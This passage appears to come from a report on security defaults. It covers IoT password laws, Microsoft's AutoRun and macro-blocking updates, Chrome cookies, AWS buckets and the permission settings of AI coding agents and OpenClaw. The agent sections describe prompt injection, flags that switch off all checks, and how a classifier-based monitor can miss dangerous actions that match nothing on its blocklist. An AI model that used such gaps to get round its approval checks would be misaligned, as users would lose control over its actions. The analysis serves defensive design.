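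A ban can change products without any fines, because large manufacturers and retailers generally obey the law and retailers do not want stock they cannot sell. The companies most likely to ignore a ban are those with no reputation to protect, and they have seen no public penalty so far.

### Whether passwords and infections have improved

Mirai shrank long before any of these laws took effect. It fell from a peak of 600,000 devices in November 2016 to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017. Antonakakis and colleagues compared infections in September and February and found that three internet providers, in Colombia, Vietnam and Brazil, accounted for about 30% of the decrease. Telefónica Colombia alone lost 38,589 infected devices, or 98.5% of its total. Such large losses on single networks suggest that the providers blocked the attack or cleaned up their customers' devices, since people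 could not have replaced their cameras that quickly.

More recent botnets have been larger. In March 2026 the US Justice Department took down servers that controlled two of them, Aisuru and Kimwolf, both of which Censys traces back to Mirai. Kimwolf then split into more than 20 competing botnets. Nokia, a network company that took part in the operation, reported that the number of devices active in botnet attacks each day rose from about 1 million to between 8 and 9 million.

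The harm could have grown even if every new device had complied with the password laws, so its growth does not show that the laws have failed. Aisuru's operators keep finding new flaws in device software, and Kimwolf gets in through a debugging service that some Android devices leave open. A unique login password would not necessarily stop either. In 2017, Antonakakis and colleagues called random passwords a first step and predicted that attackers would move on to software flaws.

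Counting vulnerable passwords is harder than counting attacks. Censys found 117,000 login pages for one kind of fiber router open to the internet and took this as a sign that many owners had kept the factory settings. But a login page looks the same whether or not the owner has changed the password. Someone would have to try the factory password to find out, and in most countries a researcher who did that to strangers' devices would risk prosecution.

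Japan changed its law so that a government research institute could try easily guessed passwords on devices across the country. The institute has done this since February 2019 in a program called NOTICE, and has asked internet providers to warn the owners when a password works. The number of devices with such passwords is the right thing to measure, but it could fall because of the warnings, new products or people throwing old devices away.

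The effect of the password laws remains unclear because none of these figures separates it from everything else that changed. A useful study would compare the factory passwords of the same models bought before and after a law took effect, in countries with and without one. The British government must publish a review of its regulations by April 2029.

### Old devices and imports

The bans apply to sales, so a camera bought in 2018 can keep its shared password for as long as it works. If people keep such devices for eight years and replace them at a steady rate, they would have replaced only about a third of those in British homes when the law took effect by December 2026. Eight years is a guess, but even with four the share would be less than two-thirds.

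Owners often cannot fix old devices properly. They may be able to change the main password, but only the maker can remove a login built into the software, and the maker may have stopped issuing updates. Censys counted more than 500,000 machines still running Boa, a web server that its developers abandoned in 2005. Not all of these machines are old, because chip makers have included Boa in software bundles used in much newer products.

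Each replacement protects the many owners who never change a factory password, because a unique password is safe from a list like Mirai's.

The second objection is that imports escape the rules, since most of these devices are made abroad. British law partly addresses this by making importers responsible. But there may be no conventional importer when someone orders a single camera through an online marketplace from an overseas seller with no local office.

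The marketplace can still remove a listing. In November 2025, OPSS served notices on two Chinese sellers whose toys posed a choking risk, and AliExpress and OnBuy removed the listings. OPSS has also worked with customs officers to stop unsafe goods sent directly to buyers. It could presumably do the same with cameras, though it would have to find each one first, and a seller can return under another name. The British government is consulting on new duties for marketplaces.

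Imports can also extend a ban's effects to other countries. Antonakakis and colleagues found that a handful of manufacturers strongly influenced which devices Mirai infected. If those companies find it cheaper to make one version for the whole world than separate ones for Britain or California, buyers in Brazil get unique passwords too. How often this has happened is unknown, and a company could just as easily keep the old software for countries without a law.

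### What a ban depends on

A ban needs a rule that an inspector can test. An inspector can detect a shared password by comparing two units from the same production line, and does not have to prove that anyone was hurt, whereas the FTC did in its case against D-Link. California's general requirement of "reasonable" security is much harder to apply, which is probably why its legislators specified what would satisfy it for passwords.

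Even the British rule can be hard to apply. Two devices may have different passwords that still come from a formula based on their serial numbers, and an inspector may not be able to tell without the maker's help. Under the regulations, whether a password is too guessable depends on what a skilled and experienced cryptographer would consider good practice, so expert opinion would decide a difficult case. A broader rule would cover more of the flaws that attackers now use, but it would also produce more of these difficult cases.

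The other requirement is a seller whom the authorities can identify and stop, whether that is the maker, an importer, a shop or a marketplace. This requirement is easier to meet for a camera, which someone has to ship and usually sell, than for a free program that strangers can copy, repackage and give away with different settings.

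## Protective defaults delivered by update to software already in use

A company that can update the software people already use can change its defaults without waiting for them to replace it. Britain's password law didn't cover cameras already in people's homes, and PCs that stayed on XP didn't get Vista's safer accounts. Microsoft updated existing software to change how it handled USB drives in 2011 and Office documents in 2022, and Google did the same for browser cookies in 2020. Amazon, by contrast, changed a storage setting in 2023 only for new storage.

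### AutoRun and USB drives

Microsoft designed AutoRun to make installing software easy. When someone inserted a CD or USB drive, Windows read a small file on it that named a program, then started that program or offered to. Worms exploited this by copying themselves, along with such a file, onto USB drives. The *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report* (Faulhaber, Lambert and colleagues, 2011) describes worms that added a false menu entry, "Open folder to view files", which installed the worm.

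Windows 7 ignored these files except on CDs and DVDs. In August 2009 Microsoft published an update that gave XP and Vista the same behaviour, but people had to find and download it themselves. According to an advisory that Microsoft (2009) kept revising, the company began offering the update through automatic updating on February 8, 2011, and two weeks later changed the process so that most PCs would install it without any action by the user. More than 500 million computers installed it within months.

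Microsoft measured the update's effect with a free malware removal tool that ran on more than 600 million PCs a month. Computerworld's *Windows XP, Vista AutoRun update reduces malware infections by 82%* (2011) gives the change for the versions that received the update, and Threatpost's *AutoRun Infections Plummet Following Upgrade* adds figures for two versions that did not. The last column covers Rimecud, a worm that relied heavily on AutoRun.

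| Windows version | Received the update in 2011? | Infections by malware that abuses AutoRun, January to May 2011 | Rimecud: change in PCs cleaned per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| XP Service Pack 2 | No, support had ended | Little change | Not given |
| XP Service Pack 3 | Yes | −62% | −2.7 |
| Vista Service Pack 1 | Yes | −68% | −1.3 |
| Vista Service Pack 2 | Yes | −82% | −2.2 |
| Windows 7 | Already had the new default | Little change | −0.1 |

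XP Service Pack 2 is the most useful comparison because it was nearly the same system but did not get the update. Differences between people who run unsupported software and those who don't are unlikely to explain such a large gap. However, the removal tool mostly reached PCs that installed updates, so the figures leave out many PCs that kept the old default.

The same update had been available as an optional download for almost 18 months. The Register's *Malware abusing Windows Autorun plummets* (2011) reports that infections peaked at about 1.8 million in June 2010, ten months after the download appeared. By May 2011, three months after the update became automatic, they had fallen to just over 400,000. Panda Security, an antivirus company, called the optional download "effectively useless" for protecting XP users. The update barely changed, so most of the difference probably came from whether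 people had to look for it.

Jerry Bryant of Microsoft told The Register that the company had waited because other firms needed time to move to newer technology.

### Macros in Office files

Macros are small programs inside documents. Companies use them to automate spreadsheets and reports, and criminals used them for years to install malware. Office disabled macros in downloaded documents but showed a yellow bar with a button that enabled them. Sophos' *That didn't last* explains that attackers used the document itself to tell the reader to press the button, often with an arrow pointing to it.

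In February 2022 Microsoft announced that it would remove the button that enables macros in Office files from the internet. According to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, Office identifies these files by the Mark of the Web, a label that Windows attaches to downloads and email attachments. Office blocks macros in marked files and shows a warning without the button. A user who wants to run the macros has to open the file's properties and tick "Unblock". Office makes exceptions for macros signed by a trusted publisher, files in trusted folders, and files whose macros the user enabled before the change.

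The block began reaching users of a preview version on April 12. On June 30 akountourides (2022), the owner of a software business, complained in *The issue with blocking internet macros by default in Office!* about what it would do to the firm's clients. On July 6 another user asked Microsoft why the block seemed to have disappeared. In a reply quoted in No Longer Set's *Microsoft Backtracks (Temporarily?) on Policy to Block All Macros* (2022), a Microsoft employee confirmed that the company was reversing the change because of feedback and apologized for starting the reversal before announcing it. Microsoft soon said the reversal was temporary and began releasing the block again on July 27. Versions for large organizations received it between October 2022 and January 2023.

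### Cookies in Chrome

Google's change protected websites whose developers had never chosen a setting. A cookie is a record that a website stores in the browser, for example to keep someone logged in. Chrome used to send a site's cookies with every request to that site, even if a different site had triggered the request. A malicious page could therefore make a visitor's browser send an instruction to the visitor's bank with the login cookie attached. Redmondmag's *SameSite Cookie Changes Rolled Back Until Summer* (2020) says Google wanted to prevent this attack, which is called cross-site request forgery.

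Developers can give a cookie a SameSite label that controls when browsers send it. Under the new default, Chrome leaves an unlabelled cookie out of most requests that other sites trigger. If a site needs its cookie in those requests, its developer has to label the cookie "None" and send it only over an encrypted connection.

Chromium's *SameSite Updates*, a log kept by the open-source project behind Chrome, records how slowly the change went out:

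| Date | Who had the new default |
|---|---|
| Early October 2019 | Half the users of two early test versions |
| October 31, 2019 | Half the users of the beta version as well |
| Week of February 17, 2020 | A small share of ordinary users |
| March 2 and 9, 2020 | Larger shares of ordinary users |
| April 3, 2020 | Test versions only, after a reversal |
| July 14, 2020 | A gradually growing share of ordinary users |
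| August 11, 2020 | All ordinary users, as they restarted Chrome |

Google temporarily reversed its SameSite cookie changes early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Temporarily rolling back SameSite Cookie Changes*, Schuh (2020) wrote that most of the web was ready for them, but that Google did not want to risk disrupting banks, online groceries, government services or healthcare.

The effect on attacks is unknown. Chromium's log contains no figures on them, and a forged request can look much like one the user meant to send.

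### New storage buckets at Amazon

Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, keep files in containers called buckets. Buckets "have always been private by default" (AWS, 2022), but an owner could make one public by mistake. Since April 2023, AWS has switched on a setting called Block Public Access for each new bucket, and the owner must turn it off before making the bucket public. AWS also disabled an older way of granting access to individual files.

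Buckets created through AWS's website already blocked public access and disabled access control lists by default. AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022) announced that new buckets created by programs and templates would get the same defaults. A redistributor's template can still turn these protections off.

In the notice, AWS promised "no change for existing buckets". A bucket that someone had made public by mistake in 2019 therefore stayed public unless its owner made it private. Because AWS runs the service, it presumably could have changed old buckets too. But some websites deliberately serve images and downloads from public buckets, and AWS could not easily have told those from the mistakes. Making them all private would have broken many websites.

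### Keeping old software working

An update that changes a setting on working computers can break things their owners rely on. Shostack (2011), a Microsoft program manager, writes in *Deeper insight into the Security Advisory 967940 update* that such a change is "never a trivial thing". Microsoft and Google took similar precautions, though not always in the same order.

One approach was to measure before changing a default. For AutoRun, Microsoft estimated the harm done by the old default. It could rarely tell how a particular PC had caught a worm, so Faulhaber and colleagues divided each infection equally among the methods that the malware was known to use. One hundred infections by a worm with four methods counted as 25 for each. By this rough method, AutoRun accounted for 43% of infections by 27 common kinds of malware in the first half of 2011. Google's tests measured which websites stopped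 working. With the macro block, Microsoft seems to have learned about much of the breakage from complaints after release.

Developers also had time to prepare. Microsoft announced the AutoRun change in April 2009, almost two years before it reached most PCs. According to Shostack, companies that needed the old behaviour began making USB drives that Windows recognized as CD drives, which the update did not affect. Chrome showed warnings in the tools web developers use to find faults.

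Both companies allowed exceptions. Microsoft left AutoRun working on CDs and DVDs because it knew of no malware spreading that way, and Shostack argued that such malware would spread slowly because people burn discs less often than they plug in USB drives. Microsoft also offered a tool that undid the update. Google let companies keep the old cookie behaviour on their own computers until at least July 2021. It also continued to send unlabelled cookies less than two minutes old in certain requests, because some login systems depended on them.

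Google described both exceptions as temporary, which gave developers a reason to fix their sites. Microsoft had refused to let customers exempt programs from User Account Control to put similar pressure on developers. The exceptions to the macro block have no end date, so a company can keep putting old spreadsheets in a trusted folder.

Releasing a change in stages limits the damage from problems that testing misses. If a hypothetical change broke something for one user in a thousand, releasing it to 1% of a billion users would affect 10,000 people, while releasing it to everyone would affect a million. A company that can quickly reverse a change also does not need to be certain about it beforehand. Google's reversal delayed its new default by about three and a half months and Microsoft's by about three weeks, both much less than the 18 months that the AutoRun update remained optional.

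### Where the attackers went

Attackers who lose one technique can switch to another, as spammers did when open relays closed, so the total benefit may be much smaller than the fall in the technique itself. Suppose a technique causes 40% of infections, and a new default stops three-quarters of those. Total infections fall by 30% if attackers do nothing else, but only by 15% if they make up half their loss in other ways. (Again, the numbers are invented.)

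After the AutoRun update, attackers at first replaced only some of the infections they had lost. Faulhaber and colleagues found that several other viruses and worms became more common on XP and Vista in the second quarter of 2011, but total infection rates on those systems still fell. On Windows 7, which already had the safer default, total infection rates rose. Some malware that had used AutoRun also began attacking a flaw in Windows shortcut files. Microsoft had fixed that flaw in August 2010, so a PC that installed updates was protected from both methods.

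Poremba (2012), in *Old Malware Problem Resurfaces*, reported that AutoRun malware had returned by December 2012, partly through PCs without the update.

Attackers moved away from macros before the block had reached most users. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* reports that use of macro attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Over the same period, campaigns using container files (which hold other files) or Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175%. Shortcut campaigns alone rose by 1,675%, though a technique that starts out rare can easily show a large percentage increase. Some container files also let attackers bypass the block, because Windows marked the container as coming from the internet but not the document inside.

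Microsoft's announcements probably caused part of this shift, as Proofpoint believes. But Microsoft had separately restricted an older kind of Excel macro in January 2022, and a few large criminal groups can change Proofpoint's figures substantially.

IBM's security researchers counted 93% fewer spam emails with macro documents in 2023 than in 2022. The new techniques did not last long either. Disk images, a container format that attackers had favoured in 2022, fell to a few percent of the containers and archives in malicious email. Attackers tried attachments for OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, in the first three months of 2023, but largely stopped around the time Microsoft blocked dangerous files inside them. Many turned to links and PDFs, which companies cannot block entirely because legitimate senders use them constantly. The flaw that attackers exploited most often through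 email in 2023 was one Microsoft had fixed in 2017, so they were again relying on people who had not updated.

Moving away from macros clearly took attackers some effort. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* found that no single replacement worked reliably enough for all of them to adopt. But Proofpoint and IBM counted malicious emails, not infected computers, so the net benefit of the macro block is much less certain than that of the AutoRun update.

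### The power to loosen a default

A company that can tighten everyone's settings overnight can loosen them just as quickly. In July 2022, Microsoft removed the macro block from PCs that already had it and announced the change only afterward. Few people were likely to notice that macros were no longer blocked. According to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Confirms Temporary Rollback of Macro Blocking Feature*, the person who asked about it was an administrator who saw, while writing instructions for employees, that the new warning no longer appeared.

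The reversal did not affect organizations whose administrators had already blocked internet macros with their own policy, because that policy overrode Microsoft's default. But Microsoft offers such policies only with the enterprise edition of Office, so customers with the small-business edition depended on the default.

Google announced its cookie reversal on the day it began, explained why, and said when it hoped to resume. Such an announcement gives customers a chance to object or protect themselves, though the company can still loosen the default.

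Taking away companies' power to change defaults by update would be a poor solution, because Windows XP users would then have kept the old AutoRun setting until they replaced their PCs. Companies would do better to announce in advance any update that loosens a default, and to leave alone settings that users have deliberately chosen. The same applies to makers of AI agents that update themselves, since an update could change which actions run without approval.

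## What agent frameworks allow by default in late 2026

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code, its agent for programmers, which edits files, runs commands and uses the internet. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's actions. The previous default, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) called "purposefully conservative", asked users to approve file edits and nearly all commands. Anthropic announced the change a week ahead in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) and promised to keep any default that users had chosen, though it might ask them once whether to switch. The change first covered most subscription plans and later all of them.

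It is hard to say whether this made Claude Code more permissive. Users now see far fewer questions, but a command the second model approves can change any file the user's account can change, and the same was true of commands users approved under the old default. The number of questions and what a command can affect are separate settings, and an agent has several others.

### The settings inside an agent's default

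- **Actions that run without asking.** An agent may show an approval prompt, a request that the user allow one action before it happens, for every action, for some or for none.
- **Files.** An agent may be able to read and change one project folder or everything the user's account can reach. Reading and changing usually have separate limits.
- **Network.** With an open connection, an agent can download programs and send data anywhere.
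- **Credentials.** An agent that uses its owner's logins can do whatever the owner can. A narrower credential limits the damage. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, for example, the user's login for the code-sharing site GitHub never enters the agent's machine, which gets a short-lived credential for that session only.
- **Instructions.** Some agents take orders only from the person at the keyboard, and others also take them through chat apps. Strangers can try as well, by hiding text that looks like an order in a web page or file the agent will read. This attack is called prompt injection.
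- **Extensions.** Other people's add-ons give an agent new tools, and the framework may load them with or without a check.

File and network limits have to be judged together. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns that an agent whose file access is limited but whose network access is not could send out the user's server login keys. If only the network is limited, the agent could alter the system to get its connection back.

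### Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's agent for programmers, protect the user in nearly opposite ways. Claude Code judges each action. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, auto mode takes these steps:

1. It applies any rules the user has written to allow or forbid particular actions.
2. It lets the agent read files and make edits in the project folder, apart from edits to sensitive files such as the scripts that run when a terminal opens.
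3. It sends nearly everything else to the second model, called the classifier. The classifier sees the user's messages and the proposed action but not the web pages and files the agent has read, so hostile text in them cannot address it directly.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent can look for another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

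Codex puts the agent in a sandbox, a set of limits on files and network addresses that the operating system enforces. The agent works without review inside the sandbox, and Codex asks the user when a command needs to go beyond it. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that any program the agent starts has the same limits.

The table shows the defaults for interactive sessions on the user's own computer. The first column describes Claude Code from version 2.1.283. The second describes Codex as OpenAI documented it in June 2026, mainly in *Agent approvals & security*.

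| Setting | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that run without asking | Reading, edits in the project folder, and whatever the classifier approves | Reading, edits and commands that stay inside the sandbox |
| Files it can change | Any the user can, if the classifier approves the command | The project and temporary folders, except Git's records and Codex's own settings |
| Files it can read | Any the user can, after one question about reading outside the project | Not limited to the project; the user can make chosen files unreadable |
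| Network | Open, but the classifier reviews commands that use it | Off for commands; web searches use OpenAI's stored copies of pages |
| Credentials | May read keys saved in the project and use them with the matching service | May read keys in readable files, but commands cannot use them online |
| Instructions | From the user; a separate check flags suspicious text from other sources | From the user; OpenAI advises treating web results as untrusted |
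| Extensions | Asks before loading tool servers listed in a project | Asks before a tool takes an action that the tool labels destructive |

Codex is stricter than Claude Code about the network but looser inside the project folder. Its sandbox would not stop the agent from deleting a day's work that had not been saved in Git, the program most programmers use to record versions of their code, and Git could not restore that work. Claude Code's classifier is meant to stop the agent from permanently destroying files that existed before the session.

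Codex's approach is closer to what Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, because a sandbox starts from no access and lists what to allow. Claude Code's classifier works mainly from a long list of things to block, such as wiping cloud storage, publishing secrets or running a program straight from the web. A dangerous action that matches nothing on the list may get through. Anthropic has reduced this risk by having the classifier treat any code repository or service it does not recognize as outside the user's organization. If the classifier gives no verdict, Claude Code refuses the action.

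Codex's default errs the other way and stops even a command that only checks the weather.

Claude Code has a sandbox too, but the user must turn it on. In the version Anthropic documented in May 2026, sandboxed commands could write only to the project folder and reach only approved internet domains, but could read almost the whole computer. If the sandbox could not start, Claude Code showed a warning and ran the commands without it, unless an organization had set it to block them. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that since version 0.150.0, Codex's sandbox fails closed on Linux and Windows, blocking forbidden paths instead of allowing them.

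Both products also behave differently in the cloud. Codex runs there in a container on OpenAI's machines, away from the user's own files. It can use the network and the project's secrets while it installs the project's dependencies, but OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent starts work, and the agent then works offline by default. The defaults are therefore weaker on a programmer's laptop, which holds more of their private data, than in the cloud.

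### Switching off the checks

Each product has an option that removes nearly every check. Claude Code's is `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, and Codex's is `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, or `--yolo` for short. The long names are worded as warnings, like sendmail's `promiscuous_relay`.

OpenAI labels its option "Elevated Risk" and "not recommended". Anthropic says that its own option "offers no protection against prompt injection or unintended actions" and should be used only in isolated environments, such as a container without internet access. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code will not start with the option enabled under administrator privileges unless it detects that it is in a sandbox. The first time someone starts an interactive session with the option, Claude Code shows a dialog asking them to accept responsibility. It records the answer and does not show the dialog again.

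A few prompts remain even then, including one for commands that would delete the user's home folder. Version 2.1.311 added a setting to remove that prompt too, called `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, despite the warnings. Some of those sessions presumably ran in containers, as Anthropic recommends, but the company did not give the share. If many did not, Claude Code's protective default at the time had no effect in perhaps a fifth of interactive sessions.

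A permissive option may be riskier if it has a friendlier name. Codex once had an option called `--full-auto`, which kept the sandbox but, by Vaughan's account, dropped the approval prompts. Vaughan writes that people used it widely in scripts because it was the easiest way to make the agent run without interruption, although the program's help text never listed it. OpenAI has since removed it.

Anthropic has blocked one way for redistributors to loosen the settings. A programmer who downloads someone else's project also downloads any Claude Code settings stored in it. Those settings can make a session stricter, but Claude Code ignores any that would start a session in auto mode or with the checks off. Redis had no such protection against people who published images with protected mode disabled.

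### One request under two configurations

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to update a project's dependencies and run the tests. Dependencies are packages of other people's code that the project uses. The agent has to read the list of packages, find newer versions online, download them, edit the list and start the tests.

This routine task runs strangers' code at two points. Installing a package can start a script that its publisher included, and the tests then run the package itself. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) describes how an attacker used an install script in early 2026 to spread a remote-control program through Axios, a popular package. Even if the agent behaves perfectly, the user can lose everything the script can reach.

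By default, Codex asks the user before the download because it needs network access. If the user approves, the installation and any scripts that come with it may run outside the sandbox. For a stricter configuration, the user can allow network access only to the package library, so that the installation stays in the sandbox, and make files containing keys unreadable. The table compares this with Codex when all the checks are off.

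| What the agent and the packages could touch | Strict configuration | All checks off |
|---|---|---|
| Files they could change | The project and temporary folders, except Git's records and Codex's own settings | Any the user's account can change |
| Files they could read | Any except those the user has made unreadable | Any the user's account can read |
| Internet addresses | The package library | Any |
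| Logins they could use | Those still readable, and only at the package library | Any saved where the user's account can read them, such as keys to servers and cloud accounts |
| When Codex asks | When a command needs more than this | Never |

With the checks off, a malicious script could copy the programmer's server keys and send them to an attacker within seconds. Under the strict configuration, it could not read the keys or contact the attacker's server. It could still change the project's code, which the programmer might later run outside the sandbox. It could also send data out through the package library if the library accepts uploads. Anthropic warns of a similar risk in letting sandboxed commands reach all of GitHub.

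Claude Code's default lies between the two. Auto mode allows the agent to install packages that the project lists. The classifier checks the installation command but not the code inside the packages, so it is better suited to catching the agent's bad decisions than to catching bad packages. Unless the user has turned on the sandbox, the packages' code runs with all the user's access.

### Tool servers and libraries for building agents

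Many extensions are MCP servers, programs that offer tools or data to agents through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. A server might let an agent search a company's documents or send messages. Some servers run on the user's computer and others on the web.

In an interactive session, Claude Code asks before it loads the MCP servers listed in a project's files. The user has little help in deciding whether to trust them, because Anthropic checks the connectors in its own directory against listing criteria but does not audit the security of any MCP server. Claude Code's sandbox doesn't contain these servers, because it applies only to shell commands and the programs those commands start. Anthropic offers a separate command for sandboxing a server, and *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) gives an example of doing the same with Codex.

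Codex always asks before an MCP tool does something destructive, but it relies on the tool's own label to identify such actions. This works when the tool's maker has filled in the label honestly, but a malicious maker can label a destructive action as harmless.

Authorization determines whether a server will accept an agent's requests, and the June 2025 version of the MCP specification left it optional. A web server that used authorization had to check that each access token (a temporary pass) was meant for that server, and could not forward the token to another service. These rules make tokens harder to misuse, but a server that required no token still met the standard. Such a server, like a MongoDB database without a password, relies on the surrounding network for protection.

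Companies that build their own agents often start from a library and choose the settings for everyone who uses the result. Since version 2.1.302 of Claude Code, agents built with Anthropic's library, the Agent SDK, have started in Manual mode, the old ask-first default. There may be nobody to ask, so the library denies any action that needs approval unless the builder has listed the tool as permitted, chosen auto mode, turned the checks off or written a function that answers each request.

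This is a fail-safe default, but it protects users only if the builder keeps it. A builder can stop the errors in a minute by writing a function that approves every request. The people who use the finished agent may never learn that the library had blocked anything. Like the makers of container images, builders are redistributors, and they have the same reason to choose whatever works the first time.

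### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a free personal assistant that people install on their own computers and talk to through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It was first released in November 2025 as Clawdbot. Within four months it had more than 250,000 stars on GitHub (a star is roughly a public bookmark). Zheng and colleagues call it the fastest-growing project in the site's history.

*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenClaw works. A program called the gateway stays connected to the user's chat apps and passes messages to the agent. The agent splits a request into steps and sends each to a language model. The user can choose among models from several companies. The agent then acts through the terminal, the browser, the file system or other services, and remembers past conversations. Users can extend it with "skills", packages of instructions and scripts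 available from a public marketplace called ClawHub.

OpenClaw is much more open than a coding agent on most of the settings above. It runs continuously, often with nobody watching, and works across the user's whole digital life. It can also receive instructions through chat apps, and it reads web pages and messages that strangers wrote. Zheng and colleagues report that earlier versions required no authentication for connections from the same computer. That resembles MongoDB's local-only default, but code from a web page open in the user's browser also runs on that computer and can try to connect.

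The skills are hard to check. Zheng and colleagues cite a study that used three scanners to look for malicious skills among 67,453 submitted to ClawHub. Of the skills that at least one scanner flagged, more than 80% were flagged by only one, and 0.69% by all three. A skill that passes one scanner may therefore fail another, though the disagreement doesn't mean that most warnings were wrong, because the scanners look for different things.

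Several academic papers call OpenClaw insecure by default, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) is about the design, and argues that OpenClaw and similar agents are dangerous because they combine four properties: they read untrusted material, act on their own, accept extensions and have access to files and credentials. Each property is manageable alone, but when an agent has all four, a sentence in a stranger's email can become a command that runs on the owner's computer.

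Li and colleagues based this on public code, documentation and a few early analyses, and don't claim to have tested it. They convincingly describe how an attack could work, but not how often one would succeed. The argument also applies to any useful personal assistant, so changing a setting would not solve the problem. But their list of 31 related projects shows that makers have some choice. One project, NanoClaw, runs its assistant inside a container.

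Zheng and colleagues are more concerned with the settings. They reviewed vulnerability databases, research papers, user reports and known incidents, and name insecure defaults and excessive privileges as the first of seven risks. They also wrote a skill that applies safer settings automatically, which would be pointless if the design were the whole problem. (Asking people to install a skill in order to be safe from skills is a little awkward.)

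The best evidence about the shipped settings comes from an experiment by Shan and colleagues, which Zheng and colleagues summarize. Across 47 attack scenarios, OpenClaw's default protections stopped only 17% of attacks on average. Researchers choose such scenarios to be difficult, so the figure doesn't mean that 83% of real attacks would work. OpenClaw also changes quickly, and a test from early 2026 may not describe the version people install in December. But even allowing for the difficulty of the scenarios, the result suggests that the defaults offered very little protection.

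The same paper summarizes another test, in which Chen and colleagues examined records of what Clawdbot did and judged 58.9% of its behaviour safe overall. They judged none of it safe when the user's wishes were ambiguous, in cases that involved no attacker. People give vague instructions all the time, so broad access is a problem even for users no attacker will ever notice.

### The case for broad access

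Least privilege is hard to apply to a general assistant because nobody knows its tasks in advance. Even sorting mail requires access to the mailbox. People use OpenClaw to check on servers, turn meeting recordings into task lists and collect news from a hundred sources, and each of these jobs needs standing access to something. A default that refused all access would be safe, but it would prevent the assistant from doing any of this work.

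Interruptions are the other difficulty. If someone starts an eight-hour job at 11 p.m. and the agent asks a question at 11:20, the job waits until morning, with seven hours and 40 minutes of work still to do. OpenAI makes the same complaint about a team of agents that must stop every few minutes, "waiting on authorization to curl google.com" (fetch Google's home page). Anthropic describes a customer, Nuro, that leaves research agents running overnight and looks at their work in the morning, which would be impossible if every command needed approval.

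Anthropic also reports that, among its business customers, people who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes for review than others. The comparison is weak, because keen and productive programmers may have adopted the mode first, and the number of changes doesn't measure their quality. Still, removing dozens of interruptions a day probably has some effect on output.

The most practical argument is that a default people can't bear will not last. Another customer, Gusto, told Anthropic that tiredness with prompts had been pushing its engineers to bypass all the checks. If a strict default sends a quarter of sessions to no protection at all, a somewhat looser one that people keep may protect more of them. Redis's protected mode met the same resistance from makers of images. (Whether the prompts were protecting anyone in the first place is a separate question.)

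These arguments are stronger against prompts than against limits on access. Codex can run with the sandbox on and the prompts off, so an overnight job never waits for an answer, though it may fail at a step the sandbox blocks. For the dependency update, a programmer who allows network access only to one package library loses very little convenience.

OpenAI's own practice supports this. According to its *Running Codex safely*, OpenAI's staff must run Codex in the sandbox and cannot choose full access. Codex can reach only expected internet destinations and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. A second agent reviews requests to go beyond these limits. Most users lack OpenAI's experts to maintain a list of allowed destinations, but OpenAI's business depends on productive agents, and it evidently doesn't think they need the whole internet. For persistent assistants like OpenClaw, the company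 adds separate agent identities and monitoring to the sandbox.

Personal assistants are harder to restrict than coding agents. A sandbox can keep a coding agent out of the user's mailbox, but a personal assistant needs the mailbox to do its work. Narrower permissions can still help. For example, an assistant could be allowed to read mail and write drafts but not send them, or to delete messages only into a folder that keeps them for a month. These limits depend on what the mail provider lets an agent's login do, which the agent's maker does not control.

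## Whether asking the user for approval protects anyone

Many agents ask the user for approval before they act, but a prompt stops a harmful action only if the user reads it, understands it, knows enough to judge it, and refuses. Because all four conditions must be met at the same prompt, modest failure rates compound. If each were met 80% of the time, independently of the others, prompts would stop only about 41% of harmful actions (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

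### What browser warnings showed

Browsers provide the best large-scale evidence that people sometimes heed warnings. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded how Chrome and Firefox users responded to 25.4 million security warnings, mostly in May and June 2013. The table gives the share of warnings that people clicked through to reach the site anyway. An SSL warning means the browser cannot confirm a site's identity.

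| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be stealing passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL warning | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People usually turned back at every warning except Chrome's SSL warning, so they do pay attention to some warnings. But the malware and password warnings were nearly always right, and people lose little by turning back from a dubious website. SSL warnings were often false alarms caused by badly configured sites. Approval prompts in agents are more like SSL warnings, because nearly all of them are about harmless commands, and refusing one holds up the user's own work.

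Browser warnings were also rare. Chrome installations that showed any SSL warnings averaged fewer than four in about five weeks. Even so, Akhawe and Felt found signs of fatigue. Users clicked through the most common SSL error 81.8% of the time, and about half of them did so within 1.7 seconds. They clicked through the less common warning for expired certificates 57.4% of the time, and took longer to do it. By contrast, programmers using Claude Code's old default had to make dozens or hundreds of decisions a day.

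Design explains part of the gap between Firefox and Chrome, but probably not all of it. Firefox also remembered which sites a user had accepted and did not repeat those warnings, while Chrome refused to open some important sites with SSL errors. A later field experiment at Google gave better evidence that design matters. A redesigned SSL warning raised the share of people who turned back by nearly 30 percentage points. Requiring extra clicks seemed to make little difference.

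Technical skill did not guarantee caution. Firefox users on Linux, who are probably more technical than most, clicked through 34.8% of password-theft warnings, compared with 8.9% on Windows, although Linux users were more careful with Chrome's malware warning. This matters for coding agents because their makers have relied on programmers' expertise.

### Understanding and judging a command

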